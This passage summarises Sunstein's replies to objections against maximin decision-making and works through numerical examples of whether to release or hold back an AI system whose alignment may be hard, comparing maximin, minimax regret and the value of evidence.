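Sunstein considers four objections to maximin. One is that the argument is trivial, because anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if they could do so while giving up almost nothing. He accepts that real decisions are rarely so easy. Eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", so Rawls's second condition may not hold.

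Some economists object that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it presupposes probabilities, which the planner does not have. Others, including Milton Friedman, deny that uncertainty without probabilities exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that wouldn't make those probabilities a sound basis for policy.

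He gives more weight to the objection that complete uncertainty is rare, since regulators can often say that a probability lies within some range. A range may be enough to settle the matter. In the first example, if the probability of the hard case is between 2 and 30 percent, holding back gives higher expected welfare at every point in the range. If the range is 0.1 to 5 percent, the answer depends on the true probability, and the planner still needs a rule.

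Sunstein concludes that the choice should depend on how much worse the worst case is and on what the planner would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology, compared with banning it, could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. He thinks a regulator could reject maximin if losing $10 million is not a serious matter. Minimax regret also favors allowing the technology, because the largest regret is $10 million from allowing it and $2 billion from banning it. His test is close to a comparison of regrets, and like minimax regret it requires the planner to judge how much better one outcome is than another.

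That judgment is hardest when the worst case is human extinction. If the benefit of proceeding in the first example were 2,000 instead of 10, an all-or-nothing planner using minimax regret would proceed and risk the loss of 1,000. Someone who thinks no benefit could compensate for extinction would refuse, and could also refuse to rely on the imperfect test, because it lets through some hard cases. An incomparably bad outcome is the best reason to prefer maximin, but it is no reason to turn down perfect evidence, which would let the planner proceed only when it was safe.

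Sunstein's defence of strong precautions applies when it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". For many risks, waiting leaves people exposed while the evidence comes in. A developer who holds back an AI system can study it in the meantime, as long as the research is safe. The case for caution is then also a case for using the time to learn, although a maximin planner would give up nothing to do so.

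Precautions can also create dangers, as Sunstein points out. Suppose that in a third possible state, alignment is easy and the system would prevent a deadly pandemic, so proceeding still yields 10 but holding back yields −2,000. If the planner can justify including this extreme state, proceeding is now the better choice under both rules. The worst result is −1,000 from proceeding and −2,000 from holding back, and the largest regrets are 1,000 and 2,010. Perfect evidence is also worth 1,000 under both rules. The maximin planner now has a reason to seek evidence because holding back no longer guarantees safety.
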